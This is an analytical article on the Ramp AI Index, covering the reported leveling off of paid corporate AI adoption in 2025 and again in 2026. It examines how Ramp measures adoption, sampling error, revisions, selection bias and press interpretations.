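# Ramp's data on the leveling off of corporate AI adoption

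## What Ramp reported in June 2025, and what happened next

The Ramp AI Index estimates each month the share of American businesses that pay for artificial intelligence. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, compiles it from its customers' transactions. In June 2025, Ramp put the figure for May at 41%. After close to ten straight months of growth, the rise seemed to have stopped. TechCrunch carried the story on 9 June, and Mousicos (2025) reported much the same a day later on the technology site Tech.co, in *New Research Reveals Corporate AI Adoption May Be Leveling Off*.

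The rise resumed that July. By October 2026 the share had reached 56.8%, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (November 2026).

AI companies and their investors are counting on business customers, who typically bring in more revenue than consumers, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Economists also watch business adoption because AI can hardly raise productivity across the economy until firms use it. Ramp (2025) presented adoption as the first leading indicator of any such gain.

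### The finding itself

The 41% was an average over companies of very different sizes. Mousicos reported that in May 2025, 49% of large businesses were paying for AI in some form, against 44% of medium-sized ones and 37% of small ones. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Summer 2026* (2026) defines large businesses as those with 100 or more employees, medium-sized ones as those with 25 to 99, and small ones as those with 24 or fewer. Ramp says these definitions can change, so they may not match the 2025 ones exactly.

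At the time, very little data could show how much adoption had leveled off. The software-industry blog SaaStr (2025) gave 41.7% for April 2025 and raised the possibility that business adoption was nearing a ceiling, but warned that this was just one data point. That caution was justified, because Ramp revises its series, so April's 41.7% and May's 41% may come from different versions of it, and the gap between them is too small to prove a decline. Ramp's *Real-time spend trends from 40,000+ U.S. businesses* (2025), which introduced its report on that year's second quarter, was more definite, saying that adoption had "plateaued after a period of hypergrowth".

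Ramp had fair grounds for reporting a plateau in the spring of 2025, since a plateau is a stretch of months in which the adoption rate barely changes, whatever happens afterwards. But nobody had good grounds for calling 41% a ceiling, meaning the highest share of firms that would ever adopt AI under given conditions. Later figures rule out a 41% ceiling for the conditions that followed.

Mousicos presented the figure alongside other signs of disappointment, including companies abandoning pilot projects and the payments firm Klarna retreating from AI customer service. These developments may well be related, but the index cannot show that they are, because it records only payments, not whether buyers were satisfied.

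### What a payments company can see

Ramp, founded in 2019, handles card purchases, invoices and expense claims for other organizations. By the summer of 2026 it had more than 70,000 customers and processed over $200 billion a year for them. Customers usually upload a receipt or bill when they buy something. Ramp identifies AI purchases from the merchant's name and the line-by-line text its software extracts from these documents. It counts a business as an adopter in any month when the business makes at least one payment for an AI product or service.

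By this measure, a company of 500 people counts as an adopter if one employee charges a single chatbot subscription to a corporate card, just as a company that has rebuilt its whole operation around AI does. But if all 500 use free chatbots or pay for them out of their own pockets, the company counts as a non-adopter, and Ramp thinks its figure is probably too low for this reason. On the other hand, firms that choose Ramp may be keener on new technology than most, which would push the figure up. Ramp called that "a fair criticism" when it launched the index. Its releases often say "U.S. businesses" when the accurate phrase is "businesses on Ramp".

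Companies pay for AI mainly through subscriptions and APIs. A subscription gives a firm access to a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, usually for a fixed fee per user. An API connects a company's own software to an AI model, and AI companies usually charge for API use by the token. Models process both input and output in tokens, which are small units of text, often a word or part of a word. Businesses were paying an average of 68 cents per million tokens in early September 2026, down from a peak of $1.15 that March, Fortune (2026) reported from Ramp's data. Prices vary widely by model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* estimated that Anthropic's most expensive model, Fable 5, cost roughly $10 per million tokens in July 2026.

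A fixed subscription costs the same no matter how much an employee uses the chatbot, while an API bill grows with use. This difference doesn't affect Ramp's adoption rate, because either kind of payment makes a firm an adopter.

Ramp and the press have both reported percentage-point changes in the adoption rate as percent changes. The headline of Ramp's August 2025 release was that adoption "grew 2%" in July. The rate rose from 41.3% to 43.3%, which is two percentage points, or a relative increase of nearly 5%. Axios similarly wrote that Anthropic's share of businesses rose 3.8% in April 2026, to 34.4%. The share rose 3.8 points, from 30.6%, which is a relative increase of about 12%.

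### Two slowdowns, fifteen months apart

Ramp reported in June 2025 that corporate AI adoption had leveled off after ten months of growth. Some accounts wrongly date the report to August 2026. The 41% figure is about 14 percentage points too low for that month.

The mistake is understandable because the index did slow again in August 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), the release on that month's data, said new adoption is still growing "but is decelerating". In its next monthly letter, Ramp put the August gain at 0.40 percentage points. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, in *Използването на AI инструменти от бизнеса забавя темп*, reported an adoption rate of 56% for August and noted that growth had also almost stopped in 2025 before speeding up at the end of the year. But that 2025 pause ran from August to October and was separate from the May plateau that made the headlines.

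| | The 2025 plateau | The 2026 slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Month described | May 2025 | August 2026 |
| Month of publication | June 2025 | September 2026 |
| Paid adoption rate | 41% | 56% at first, 55.2% after revision |
| Reported at the time as | a leveling off after about ten months of growth | a gain of 0.4 points |
| Next readings | a slight fall in June, then 43.3% in July | 55.9% in September, 56.8% in October |

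"August 2026" is itself ambiguous, since Ramp publishes each month's data the following month. The August release covered July and showed no leveling off after ten months of growth. Adoption reached a record 55.7% in July, according to the summer report, about five points above the figure in the previous quarter's report. Ramp did warn in the August release that businesses were "hitting their limit on AI spend", and a reader who half remembered the 2025 headlines could easily have combined the two.

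Revisions can also make a rise look like a fall. Ramp's current data show adoption rising 0.4 points in August 2026 to 55.2%, which implies a revised July figure of about 54.8%. But Ramp first published 55.7% for July, before lowering its estimates for both months. A comparison between two months is only safe when both figures come from the same published version of the series, which economists call a vintage. On a single vintage, the rate for September 2026 was 12.1 points higher than a year earlier.

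The 2025 episode was sharper than the one in 2026, though also brief. The number of paying firms fell in June 2025. Ara Kharazian, the Ramp economist who runs the index, then reported in *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (2025) that July had reversed the decline, though growth remained slower than the jumps of several points a month seen earlier that year. In 2026, the adoption rate kept rising through the slowdown, by 0.4 points in August, a little over 0.6 in September and about one in October.

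### Payers, spending and use

Both episodes concern the number of firms that pay for AI at all. "AI adoption is leveling off" can also mean that firms have stopped increasing their spending on AI, or that people have stopped increasing their use of it. Any of the three can happen without the others.

The Information's *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT Subscriptions* reported that the share of Ramp customers paying for AI slipped from 42.5% in May 2025 to 42% in June. (A month earlier, the May figure had been 41%; the 42.5% comes from a newer version of the data.) Kharazian told The Information that more companies were canceling chatbot subscriptions. Even so, API spending and total corporate spending on AI kept rising.

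In August 2026 the pattern reversed, with slightly more firms paying for AI while the heaviest spenders cut back. Among the top 1% of AI-buying firms by spending per employee, the median fell 9.7% in a month, from $7,976 to $7,205. Ramp cautioned that estimates for so small a group are volatile and that engineers take holidays in August. Still, investors watch this group because about 1% of businesses bring in some 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies. A thousand new customers with one subscription each would raise the adoption rate but replace almost none of that revenue.

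Until the middle of 2026, the index showed which firms were paying for AI but not how much. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), published on 9 June, added spending per employee. The median firm that paid for AI was then spending $11.38 per employee a month, about the price of one seat on a business chatbot plan.

Spending on AI can also differ from use, mostly because token prices change. In the week ending 23 October 2026, businesses in Ramp's token data used 37.1% more tokens than in the same week of the previous month but spent only 8.9% more on them, so the average price per token was about 21% lower (1.089 / 1.371 ≈ 0.79). Lower prices also explain why token spending hardly grew in August and September 2026 although token volumes rose. Anyone looking only at spending in those two months would have wrongly concluded that use had leveled off.

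Token counts are also imperfect. They come from customers of a Ramp product for managing token spending, a group that Ramp does not consider representative of all the AI spending it handles. Token counts can also grow faster than the work that gets done. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) pointed out that a workflow can consume far more tokens than a year ago with no change in what the user wanted, because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, often generate more text and code along the way. A 37% rise in tokens is therefore good evidence that use grew, but not a reliable measure of how much.

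Much AI use also never produces a payment that Ramp could see. Google began including its Gemini chatbot in its office software in 2025, for a slightly higher base price, and Microsoft makes some Copilot features free to business users. The Information suggested that such offers might be drawing companies away from paid chatbots. A firm that cancels ChatGPT and moves its staff to a bundled assistant can drop out of Ramp's count while its employees use AI as much as before. Productivity depends on use rather than on payments. Workplace Insight's *AI adoption slows in workplaces despite hype and massive investment* observed that most of the expected gain depends on AI becoming part of everyday business processes; limited or experimental use would bring little of it.

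Surveys can capture AI use that doesn't show up in payments, though they measure different things. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau's business survey. In a separate survey of individuals, about 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. This matches Ramp's 41% for May 2025 only by coincidence, since Ramp's figure is the share of companies that paid for AI rather than the share of people who say they use it.

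## How Ramp turns payments into an adoption rate

The 2025 plateau and the 2026 slowdown both consist of movements of about a percentage point or less in Ramp's adoption rate. Whether movements that small mean anything depends on how Ramp calculates the rate.

### From a receipt to a percentage

Ramp starts with the card purchases, invoices, and ACH transfers (direct transfers between US bank accounts) that it processes for its customers. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Ryan Stevens, who directs applied science at Ramp, put bank transfers at 66% of all spending in the company's data. Counting only card purchases would capture an employee's chatbot subscription but could easily miss a firm that pays for a large contract by invoice.

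Ramp next identifies who received the money. Card networks give merchants category codes, but Stevens judged them insufficient for identifying merchants consistently, so Ramp keeps its own merchant database. Payments to OpenAI are then easy to classify, since OpenAI sells little besides AI. But a payment to Google could be for advertising, cloud storage, office software or AI, so Ramp checks the line items on the customer's receipt or bill.

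This method may not work well for companies that sell many things. In his own study, Stevens counted only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. He left out Google, Microsoft and Meta because he found spending on their AI products too hard to separate from other spending. Ramp does publish an adoption figure for Google, and the same difficulty applies to it.

Ramp also has to decide what counts as AI. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) describes a classification that covers language models, coding agents, API tokens, image and video generators, AI search and research software, model-hosting services, and rented GPUs, the chips that run most AI. When Ramp profiled its heaviest spenders in June 2026, it called its definition of an AI vendor "fairly narrow", meaning model providers, infrastructure companies and a few specialists. Under a definition like that,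 a firm whose only AI is a paid add-on to its accounting software may not count as an adopter. This omission is growing, since 14% of traditional software vendors billed for an AI feature in the year to July 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, according to Ramp's summer report.

Ramp then counts the adopters. Any AI payment in the month makes a firm an adopter, so the amount it paid no longer matters.

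If 40 of 100 firms pay $20 a month for a chatbot, one pays $1 million, and the rest pay nothing, the adoption rate is 41%. If the biggest buyer doubles its contract, total spending almost doubles but the rate stays at 41%. If one of the $20 subscribers cancels, spending falls by about 0.002% and the rate drops to 40%. Economists call this rate firm-weighted because every firm counts equally. An employment-weighted rate would count each firm by its number of employees.

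Ramp's stated rule counts a firm as an adopter only in months when it pays for AI, so a firm that pays for a full year in January could go uncounted in February. Ramp says it also uses contract data, which may help, but it doesn't mention spreading annual payments over the year. A shift toward annual billing could therefore lower the adoption rate even if no firm stopped using AI.

Kharazian and colleagues used a stricter test in their study of jobs, counting a firm as an adopter only once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. This rules out "one-off employee experiments". About 26% of the firms met this test (5,633 of 21,559), compared with about 45% in the index late in 2025. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the study also dropped firms that took up AI before Ramp had enough history on them. But a $100 minimum would exclude many firms that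 pay for AI. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) found that about 63% of the small businesses paying for AI in 2025 spent no more than $40 a month on it.

Last, Ramp sorts firms by sector and size using models rather than the firms' own descriptions. The models predict each firm's sector under the standard North American industry classification and assign a size class from internal and outside data on revenue and headcount. Classification mistakes add error to the sector and size figures but don't affect the overall adoption rate.

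### Errors that push the rate down, and one that pushes it up

Ramp's records miss free tools, personal accounts and AI bundled with other software. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which introduced 14 Ramp series in the bank's public database, also notes these gaps. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) said Ramp was probably undercounting many businesses that use Gemini inside Google's office software.

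Ramp's data also excludes payments made outside Ramp. A company might run its travel and office expenses through Ramp but pay OpenAI with a card from its old bank. Ramp would count that company as a non-adopter, however much it spends on AI.

All of these errors make the rate too low. The choice of firms makes it too high, at least as a measure of American business as a whole. In an April 2026 account of its data, Ramp said its customers grow faster than the average US business and that most US firms are smaller than its typical customer. But it also said that software startups make up less than 10% of its active customers, and that its largest segments include health care, manufacturing and construction as well as software and finance.

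Still, a construction firm that picks a newish, heavily automated payments company may not be a typical construction firm. To address this, Ramp publishes the rates by size and sector so that researchers can reweight them to match the economy. Reweighting is worthwhile, but it can't correct much. In September 2026 the rate was 50.0% for small businesses, 62.5% for medium-sized ones and 65.7% for large ones. Giving small businesses all the weight would lower the overall rate from 55.9% to 50.0%, the lowest that reweighting by size alone could produce.

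A sample with too many venture-backed firms will overstate AI adoption even after it is reweighted by sector. Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, reported that who funded a company predicts its AI use better than its sector does. In the underlying paper, 34.0% of adopters had venture capital funding, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted AI. Ramp added a funding filter only in June 2026.

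JPMorganChase's data offer the best available comparison for gauging the resulting bias, because they also come from payments rather than survey answers. Of 4.6 million small businesses with Chase accounts, 17.7% had paid for AI at some point by December 2025. Among firms with employees, the figure was 26.1%. Ramp's rate for November 2025 was 45%, even though Ramp counts a firm only in months when it pays for AI, while JPMorganChase counts any firm that has ever paid.

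The gap persists within industries. By December 2025, 39.3% of the small information firms in Chase's sample had ever paid for AI, while 53.7% of those in Kharazian and colleagues' sample had passed the $100 test. In construction, the figures were 8.9% and 15.1%. Firm size must explain some of the gap, since JPMorganChase left out firms with more than three business accounts or more than three locations, and its sample includes many businesses with no employees. Records from deposit accounts may also miss AI bought on another bank's credit card. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the most likely remaining explanation is that firms on Ramp are keener on AI than their peers.

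Ramp has answered the selection criticism in two ways. Its first answer, given at the launch in April 2025, was that its figure might still be too low because it can't see some AI use. This is a weak defense because nobody has measured the selection error or the unseen use well, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

The second answer, from April 2026, is better. It describes Ramp's customers as "high-growth, fast-moving, tech-forward businesses" whose habits others will eventually copy, so that trends on Ramp show where business in general is going. That may be right, but it is different from a claim about American business today. If Ramp's customers adopt AI early, they will also have fewer non-adopters left early on, so growth could stall on Ramp while it continues among the firms that follow.

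Like Ramp, the St. Louis Fed left out the words "on Ramp" when it summarized the September 2026 data, writing that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI.

Bias in the measured adoption rate does less harm to the trend. If the sample always overstated adoption by 20 points, it would still show when growth stopped. But a bias that changed from month to month would distort the trend.

Ramp also has a commercial interest. It sells software for managing AI costs, which it launched that July, and it gains when finance chiefs believe that AI bills are growing fast and are hard to control (Ramp, 2026). In the launch announcement, Ramp went beyond its own research and said that the customers who spend most on AI had doubled their revenue "because they know where AI creates value". Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) had shown only that heavy AI spenders grew faster than firms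 that spent nothing on AI, and Kharazian and colleagues found that adopters were already growing faster than never-adopters before they adopted.

None of this is evidence that Ramp deliberately skews the adoption rate. The company has published declines and flat months as readily as gains, lets anyone download the results, and says it turns away hedge funds that want to buy its data. But outsiders can't inspect the underlying transactions, so they have to trust how Ramp classifies them.

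### How small a change can be real

Even with perfect classification, the monthly figures would still partly reflect chance, because a slightly different set of customers would have produced a slightly different change. A short calculation gives the size of this effect.

Take the same *n* firms in two consecutive months. A share *b* of them start paying for AI and a share *c* stop. Score each firm +1 if it started, −1 if it stopped and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is *b* − *c*, which is the change in the adoption rate. The average of the squared scores is *b* + *c*, since +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance of one firm's score is the second quantity minus the square of the first, and for an average over *n* firms it shrinks by a factor of *n*. The standard error of the change, the typical size of a movement due to chance alone, is therefore

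√[(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*]

If 2% of firms start paying for AI in a given month, 2% stop, and the sample holds 30,000 firms, about what Ramp had in the spring of 2025, the standard error of the monthly change in the adoption rate is √(0.04 / 30,000), or about 0.12 percentage points. Statisticians usually take a change seriously only if it is at least two standard errors, or about 0.23 points here. By this standard, a fall of 0.1 points is noise. A fall of 0.7 points is six standard errors and would almost never happen by chance.

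The 2% rates are assumptions, but the standard error isn't very sensitive to them. If 4% started and 4% stopped, it would be 0.16 points.

Most firms that pay for AI in one month also pay in the next, and most that don't pay still don't, so most of the sampling error cancels out of the monthly change. Treating each month as a fresh sample of firms, like two separate opinion polls, would give a standard error of 0.40 points when adoption is near 42%, more than three times too large.

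By the autumn of 2026 the sample had passed 85,000 firms, which on the same assumptions lowers the standard error to about 0.07 points. August's gain of 0.4 points was nearly six times that. Estimates for individual sectors are less precise. In a sector with 3,000 firms (again an assumption), the standard error would be 0.37 points, so the 0.1-point dip that Ramp recorded for the information sector in September 2026 can't be distinguished from sampling noise.

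The formula accounts only for sampling error, though, and it assumes that Ramp's customers are a random sample. It also assumes that the firms are the same in both months, but Ramp is growing fast, so its customer base changes.

### New customers can move the rate by themselves

Ramp launched the index with data on more than 30,000 businesses. By late November 2025 the number was above 40,000, according to a chart note in *AI adoption rates starting to flatten out across all firm sizes* (2025), by the chief economist of the asset manager Apollo. The index covered more than 70,000 businesses in June 2026 and more than 85,000 that autumn.

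Growth on this scale can change the adoption rate even if no firm changes its behavior. Suppose 57% of 70,000 firms, or 39,900, pay for AI. Then 15,000 new customers join, and 45% of them, or 6,750, pay for AI. The combined rate is 46,650 out of 85,000, or 54.9%, a drop of 2.1 points even though no firm canceled anything. If 70% of the new customers had been paying, the rate would have risen to 59.3%.

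Ramp's round numbers suggest that its sample grew by about 3,000 firms a month between April 2025 and October 2026. If 3,000 new firms with a 45% adoption rate join 70,000 firms with a 57% rate, the overall rate drops by about 0.5 percentage points, which would be enough to cancel out a gain the size of August's.

It is unknown whether new Ramp customers are really less likely to pay for AI than established ones, but they may appear to be because a company that has just joined may take some months to move all its bills to Ramp. If the company already pays for ChatGPT, Ramp counts it as a non-adopter until it moves that subscription.

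Ramp corrects for this problem in a separate index, which tracks how businesses divide their spending among categories such as software, travel and legal services. Kharazian's *Ramp Spend Share Index* describes models that remove the rise in spending when a customer joins Ramp and the decline when one leaves. The method then compares only businesses active in consecutive months, much as retailers report sales growth at stores open in both years. It also caps the influence of each size group.

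Ramp's published method for the AI Index includes none of these steps. Ramp doesn't say that it follows the same firms from month to month, or give a minimum level of activity for a firm to count, whereas the jobs study required $5,000 a month in total spending through Ramp. Ramp may make adjustments it hasn't described, but under the published method, a change in the AI Index combines changes in what existing customers did with the effect of customers joining or leaving.

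An inflow of new customers could not plausibly have produced the whole climb from 41% to 56.8%. If the original 30,000 firms had stayed at 41%, the other 55,000 would need a rate of about 65%. A monthly change of half a point in either direction could much more easily result from changes in the customer base. A version of the AI Index restricted to firms present in both months would show whether it did, and Ramp evidently has the tools to make one.

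### When the past changes

Ramp revises its figures for at least two reasons: late transactions and improvements to the software that recognizes AI purchases. The improvements can change a figure substantially.

The first notable revision concerned the decline in adoption in June 2025, which Ramp initially put at 0.5 points. A month later, Kharazian said that a software update, which better captured some API spending and newly introduced subscriptions, had "moderated" the decline, without giving the new figure. By the calculation above, a decline of 0.5 points is clear, at more than four standard errors. If the update reduced it to as little as 0.1 points, the decline was less than one standard error and indistinguishable from no change.

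Ramp measured Google's share of businesses at 1% to 2% until its November 2025 release, when it improved its tracking of API use and the figure rose to about 4%.

The June 2026 rebuild changed the estimates more. Ramp's release on May's data put OpenAI at 39.5% of businesses, down 0.1 points from April, and Anthropic at 41%, up 2.5 points. Those changes imply April shares of about 39.6% for OpenAI and 38.5% for Anthropic, but a month earlier Axios had reported Ramp's April shares as 32.3% and 34.4%.

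| Figure | First version | Later version | Reason Ramp gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the overall rate, June 2025 | 0.5 points | smaller, size not given | better capture of API spending and new subscriptions |
| Google's share, late 2025 | 1% to 2% | about 4% | better capture of API use |
| OpenAI's share, April 2026 | 32.3% | about 39.6% (implied) | better capture of enterprise spending |
| Anthropic's share, April 2026 | 34.4% | about 38.5% (implied) | better capture of enterprise spending |
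| Overall rate, July 2026 | 55.7% | about 54.8% (implied) | none |
| Anthropic's share, August 2026 | 43.8% | 43.5% | none |

The news in April was that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among Ramp's customers. But if Ramp calculated the monthly changes on the rebuilt series, OpenAI was still about a percentage point ahead in April, and Anthropic didn't pass it until May. Ramp's summer report kept April as the date.

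The rebuild seems to have barely changed the overall adoption rate. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) gave a rate of 44.8% for October 2025, up 0.9 points from September, which puts September 2025 at 43.9%. In the rebuilt series, the September 2026 rate of 55.9% was 12.1 points higher than a year earlier, which puts September 2025 at 43.8%. This checks only one month, and the rebuild may have changed the 2026 figures more.

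A vendor's share can jump by seven points while the overall adoption rate stays flat, probably because many businesses pay more than one vendor. In September 2026, 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 84.4%, but only 55.9% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.5%, or just over half of all payers, must have paid both companies. When Ramp's software detects an OpenAI invoice it used to miss, Ramp often already counts the customer because of another AI purchase, so OpenAI's share rises without changing the overall rate.

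The overall rate is much more reliable than the vendor shares for judging whether adoption has plateaued, but it can still be revised. Figures in Ramp's letter *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* imply a cut of about 0.9 points to the July 2026 rate, more than twice the gain Ramp then reported for August. The letter doesn't explain the change. Late transactions are an unlikely cause, since a late payment can turn a non-adopter into an adopter but not the reverse. Ramp could have changed how it classifies purchases or added more firms that don't pay for AI to the sample.

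## Paid adoption in 2025: the May plateau and the pauses that followed

Ramp's adoption rate stalled three times in 2025: in May and June, in September, and in November. Each time it was rising again within two months, but growth slowed for good that year. The rate rose by several points a month early in 2025 and by a little under one point a month on average after June.

Kharazian put the rate at 35.5% when Ramp launched the index in mid-April, according to TBPN's *Ramp's economist* (2025), a digest of an interview on that technology talk show. Human Progress' *Business AI adoption crossed 50% for the first time* quotes a later Ramp release that gives 35% for March 2025. The figures below are Ramp's own, except for April's, which comes from SaaStr.

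| Month in 2025 | Paid adoption rate | Reported change, in points | Published | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | about 35% | — | April 2025 | — |
| April | 41.7% | — | undated | — |
| May | 41% | leveling off | June 2025 | 42.5% (July 2025) |
| June | 41.3% | −0.5, later −0.1 | 14 August 2025 | 42% (July 2025) |
| July | 43.3% | +2.0 | 14 August 2025 | — |
| August | 44.5% | +1.2 | 9 September 2025 | — |
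| September | 43.8% | −0.7 | 8 October 2025 | 43.9% (implied, November 2025) |
| October | 44.8% | +0.9 | 19 November 2025 | — |
| November | 45% | flat | 10 December 2025 | — |
| December | 46.6% | +1.6 | 14 January 2026 | — |

The versions disagree most about May and June. The higher figures, 42.5% for May and 42% for June, come from The Information, while the other version has 41% and 41.3%. Mixing the two can exaggerate the change in either direction, from a gain of one percentage point (41% to 42%) to a loss of 1.2 points (42.5% to 41.3%).

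The later pauses nearly disappear in quarterly figures. The rate was 41.3% in June, 43.8% in September and 46.6% in December, so it rose 2.5 points in one quarter and 2.8 in the next. These figures also come from different releases of the data, but a revision of a few tenths of a point would not change the pattern much.

In the spring, by contrast, the rate rose by about six points between March and May, and SaaStr's figure suggests that most of the rise came in April. In a sample of about 30,000 firms, that would mean close to 2,000 more paying customers in a single month. Some of them probably bought in April what they would otherwise have bought in May or June, which by itself would produce a pause.

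### The spring stall

Mousicos counted about ten months of growth before the May plateau. But Kharazian described a much longer rise, telling The Information that the share had climbed steadily from the start of 2023 until its first fall in June.

That first fall all but vanished once Ramp had updated its software. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?*, published that October, gave it as 0.1 points, which is within sampling noise. The plateau itself survived the revision, since a fall of 0.1 points to 41.3% means that May stood at about 41.4%. (The revision is a little odd. Ramp said the update captured more AI spending, which should raise the rate, yet June's figure dropped from 42% to 41.3%. Something else must have changed too.)

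SaaStr, writing about the April figure, asked whether adoption was approaching a ceiling. One argument that it was held that the easiest customers, technically skilled companies with simple uses in mind, had already bought. More traditional firms would take longer, partly because finance chiefs had begun to demand results. But SaaStr also argued that the apparent slowdown might reflect the timing of corporate budgets and purchases rather than a ceiling. Large companies can take 12 to 18 months to buy software, and most had set their 2025 budgets in the third quarter of 2024, when AI still looked experimental. SaaStr considered the 2026 budgets the real test.

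The calendar argument doesn't explain Ramp's adoption rate well, because a firm can buy a single chatbot subscription without an 18-month purchasing process. Slow procurement and tight budgets could limit the size of AI contracts, but they should have much less effect on whether a firm pays for AI at all. Growth also resumed in July, halfway through a budget year.

SaaStr's description of growth as flattening since late 2024 also conflicts with Ramp's figures, which show the steepest climb of the whole period in the spring of 2025.

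Ramp also took the slowdown seriously, and promised on the web page for its *Summer 2025 Business Spending Report* (2025) to explain the trends behind it. This was awkward by mid-August, because Kharazian's post directing readers to the report's discussion of "softening AI adoption" also announced a two-point rebound in July. Manufacturing and construction led the rebound, gaining three points each.

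### Did GPT-5 cause the rise in August?

The adoption rate rose 1.2 points in August 2025, the month OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, and OpenAI gained more business customers than any other AI company. In *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch*, Kharazian (2025) linked the rise to the release, crediting the model's better reasoning and efficiency with bringing AI to industries that had been slow to adopt it. Adoption rose three points in finance and two in manufacturing, and stayed flat at 72% among technology firms.

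The only evidence that the GPT-5 launch raised adoption in August is that the two coincided. The link is plausible, since a famous product launch gets people to try things and OpenAI did lead that month. But the adoption rate had risen faster in July, before GPT-5 was released, and so had OpenAI's share, by 1.7 points against 1.5 in August. If the launch did raise adoption, it did so while growth was otherwise slowing.

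Kharazian also wrote that OpenAI had grown faster than its main rival, Anthropic, for the first time since May. But Ramp's July figures, as first published, show OpenAI gaining 1.7 points that month and Anthropic 1.5. In September OpenAI's share fell by 0.9 points, so the effect of GPT-5 either wore off within weeks or was never large.

Futurism's *Working Hands* reported that AI use at American companies had plateaued at around 40% on Ramp's estimate, and noted that this came after a disappointing summer in which models like GPT-5 fell short of expectations. One writer thus used GPT-5 to explain a rise and another mentioned it as background to a plateau, in the same index and within a few months of each other, so the model's timing tells us very little about why adoption rose or leveled off.

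Ramp could test the idea because its transaction records include dates. If GPT-5 attracted new corporate customers, first payments to OpenAI should have jumped in the days after the launch, with no similar jump in first payments to other AI vendors.

The September release appears to misstate OpenAI's share for August. It gives 35%, but a gain of 1.5 points on July's 35.1% makes about 36.6%, and the October release implies 36.5%. Using the 35% figure would make OpenAI's fall in September look like a rise.

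### September: a broad fall that missed large firms

The drop in paid adoption from 44.5% to 43.8% was the clearest decline of the year. Ramp found that adoption rose only in technology and in restaurants, the industry with the lowest adoption in the data. Small and medium-sized businesses saw large declines, while adoption among large businesses rose. Anthropic, until then the fastest-growing AI company of the year, gained only 0.1 points.

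Chance can't explain a fall of 0.7 percentage points in a sample of this size. New customers might explain part of it. For them to explain all of it, about 2,000 firms would have had to join some 40,000 existing ones in a single month, with only 30% of the newcomers paying for AI. That is possible, but it is more likely that some smaller firms stopped paying.

Kharazian thought the fall might be a short-term blip, mainly because a growing share of customers were keeping their AI subscriptions and contracts were getting larger. A team led by Rishi Jaluria at the investment bank RBC Capital Markets was more pessimistic. In a note to investors, described in Business Insider's *Ruh Roh. Analysts sense a chill in enterprise AI demand*, the team saw a potential pause in enterprise adoption. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google were all reporting very strong demand for AI, but the team argued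 that it came largely from training and running models and from companies built around AI, without a broad surge among traditional businesses. Their evidence included September's fall in Ramp's data.

The article called it the first measurable pullback since adoption began to accelerate in 2023, whereas Ramp called it the second decline of 2025. "First measurable" is arguably the better description, since June's fall has shrunk to 0.1 points.

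Ramp's breakdown supports only part of RBC's case. Technology was one of the two industries where adoption grew, as one would expect if demand was concentrated among AI-minded firms. But "enterprise" usually means large companies, and those kept adopting. The possible causes listed in the article included fatigue with pilot programs and worries about privacy, which sound more like problems at a big corporation than reasons for a 15-person firm to cancel a chatbot. RBC may still have been right about who was behind the big technology companies' sales, which an adoption rate doesn't measure.

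Jeffrey Roach, chief economist of the brokerage LPL Financial, examined the same data in *AI Adoption Rates Will Likely Rise From Here*. He noted a slowdown among small and medium-sized firms, "but probably not for long". He thought temporary worries about growth and inflation might have held them back, and that pressure on profit margins would lead them to adopt AI. Adoption did rise, as he expected, but Ramp's figures don't show whether his explanation was right.

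The paid adoption rate recovered its losses in October. Anthropic's share rose 2.1 points that month, and Ramp reported that adoption grew fastest among retailers, rising two points to 36%.

### "Levelling off" at 40%

Even so, the most pessimistic coverage of the year came after the October rebound. In late November, The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* reported that AI use at American firms had risen to 40% in early 2025 on Ramp's measure "before levelling off". It also cited a decline in the Census Bureau's survey and weak results from surveys of workers. But Ramp's latest published figure was then 44.8%, nearly five points above the supposed plateau. "Levelling off" described the most recent months better, since the rate had risen by only 0.3 points between August and October.

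The magazine offered several explanations. Firms might be putting off investment until the economy looked clearer, middle managers might be quietly winding down projects their bosses had announced, or users might have found the returns disappointing. It also noted that American households slowed their purchases of computers in the late 1980s, before buying them in huge numbers in the 1990s. That precedent is a good reason not to assume that a pause is the end of growth, but one example is not enough to estimate how often or how soon technologies recover from a pause.

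Pixel Envy's blog post *A Questionable A.I. Plateau* replied that The Economist had been selective. Ramp's chart by sector showed paid adoption more than doubling in many industries since October 2024, even in hotels and restaurants. This usefully corrects the impression that businesses had lost interest, but it doesn't refute a plateau. Much of the year's growth came before June, so a comparison with the previous October would show a large increase even if growth had stopped since. The post itself found a plateau plausible, on the grounds that current AI tools, like interns, can take on only so much work.

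Apollo's *AI Adoption Rates Starting to Flatten Out* concluded from Ramp and Census Bureau data that adoption was starting to flatten among firms of every size. That was too broad for September, when adoption was still rising among large firms on Ramp, but it fit October's figures fairly well.

### November, and what would restart growth

In November the rate held at 45%, with no change among small, medium-sized or large businesses. The Stack's *AI adoption is now flat across US businesses, index finds* said this wasn't necessarily the end of a bubble.

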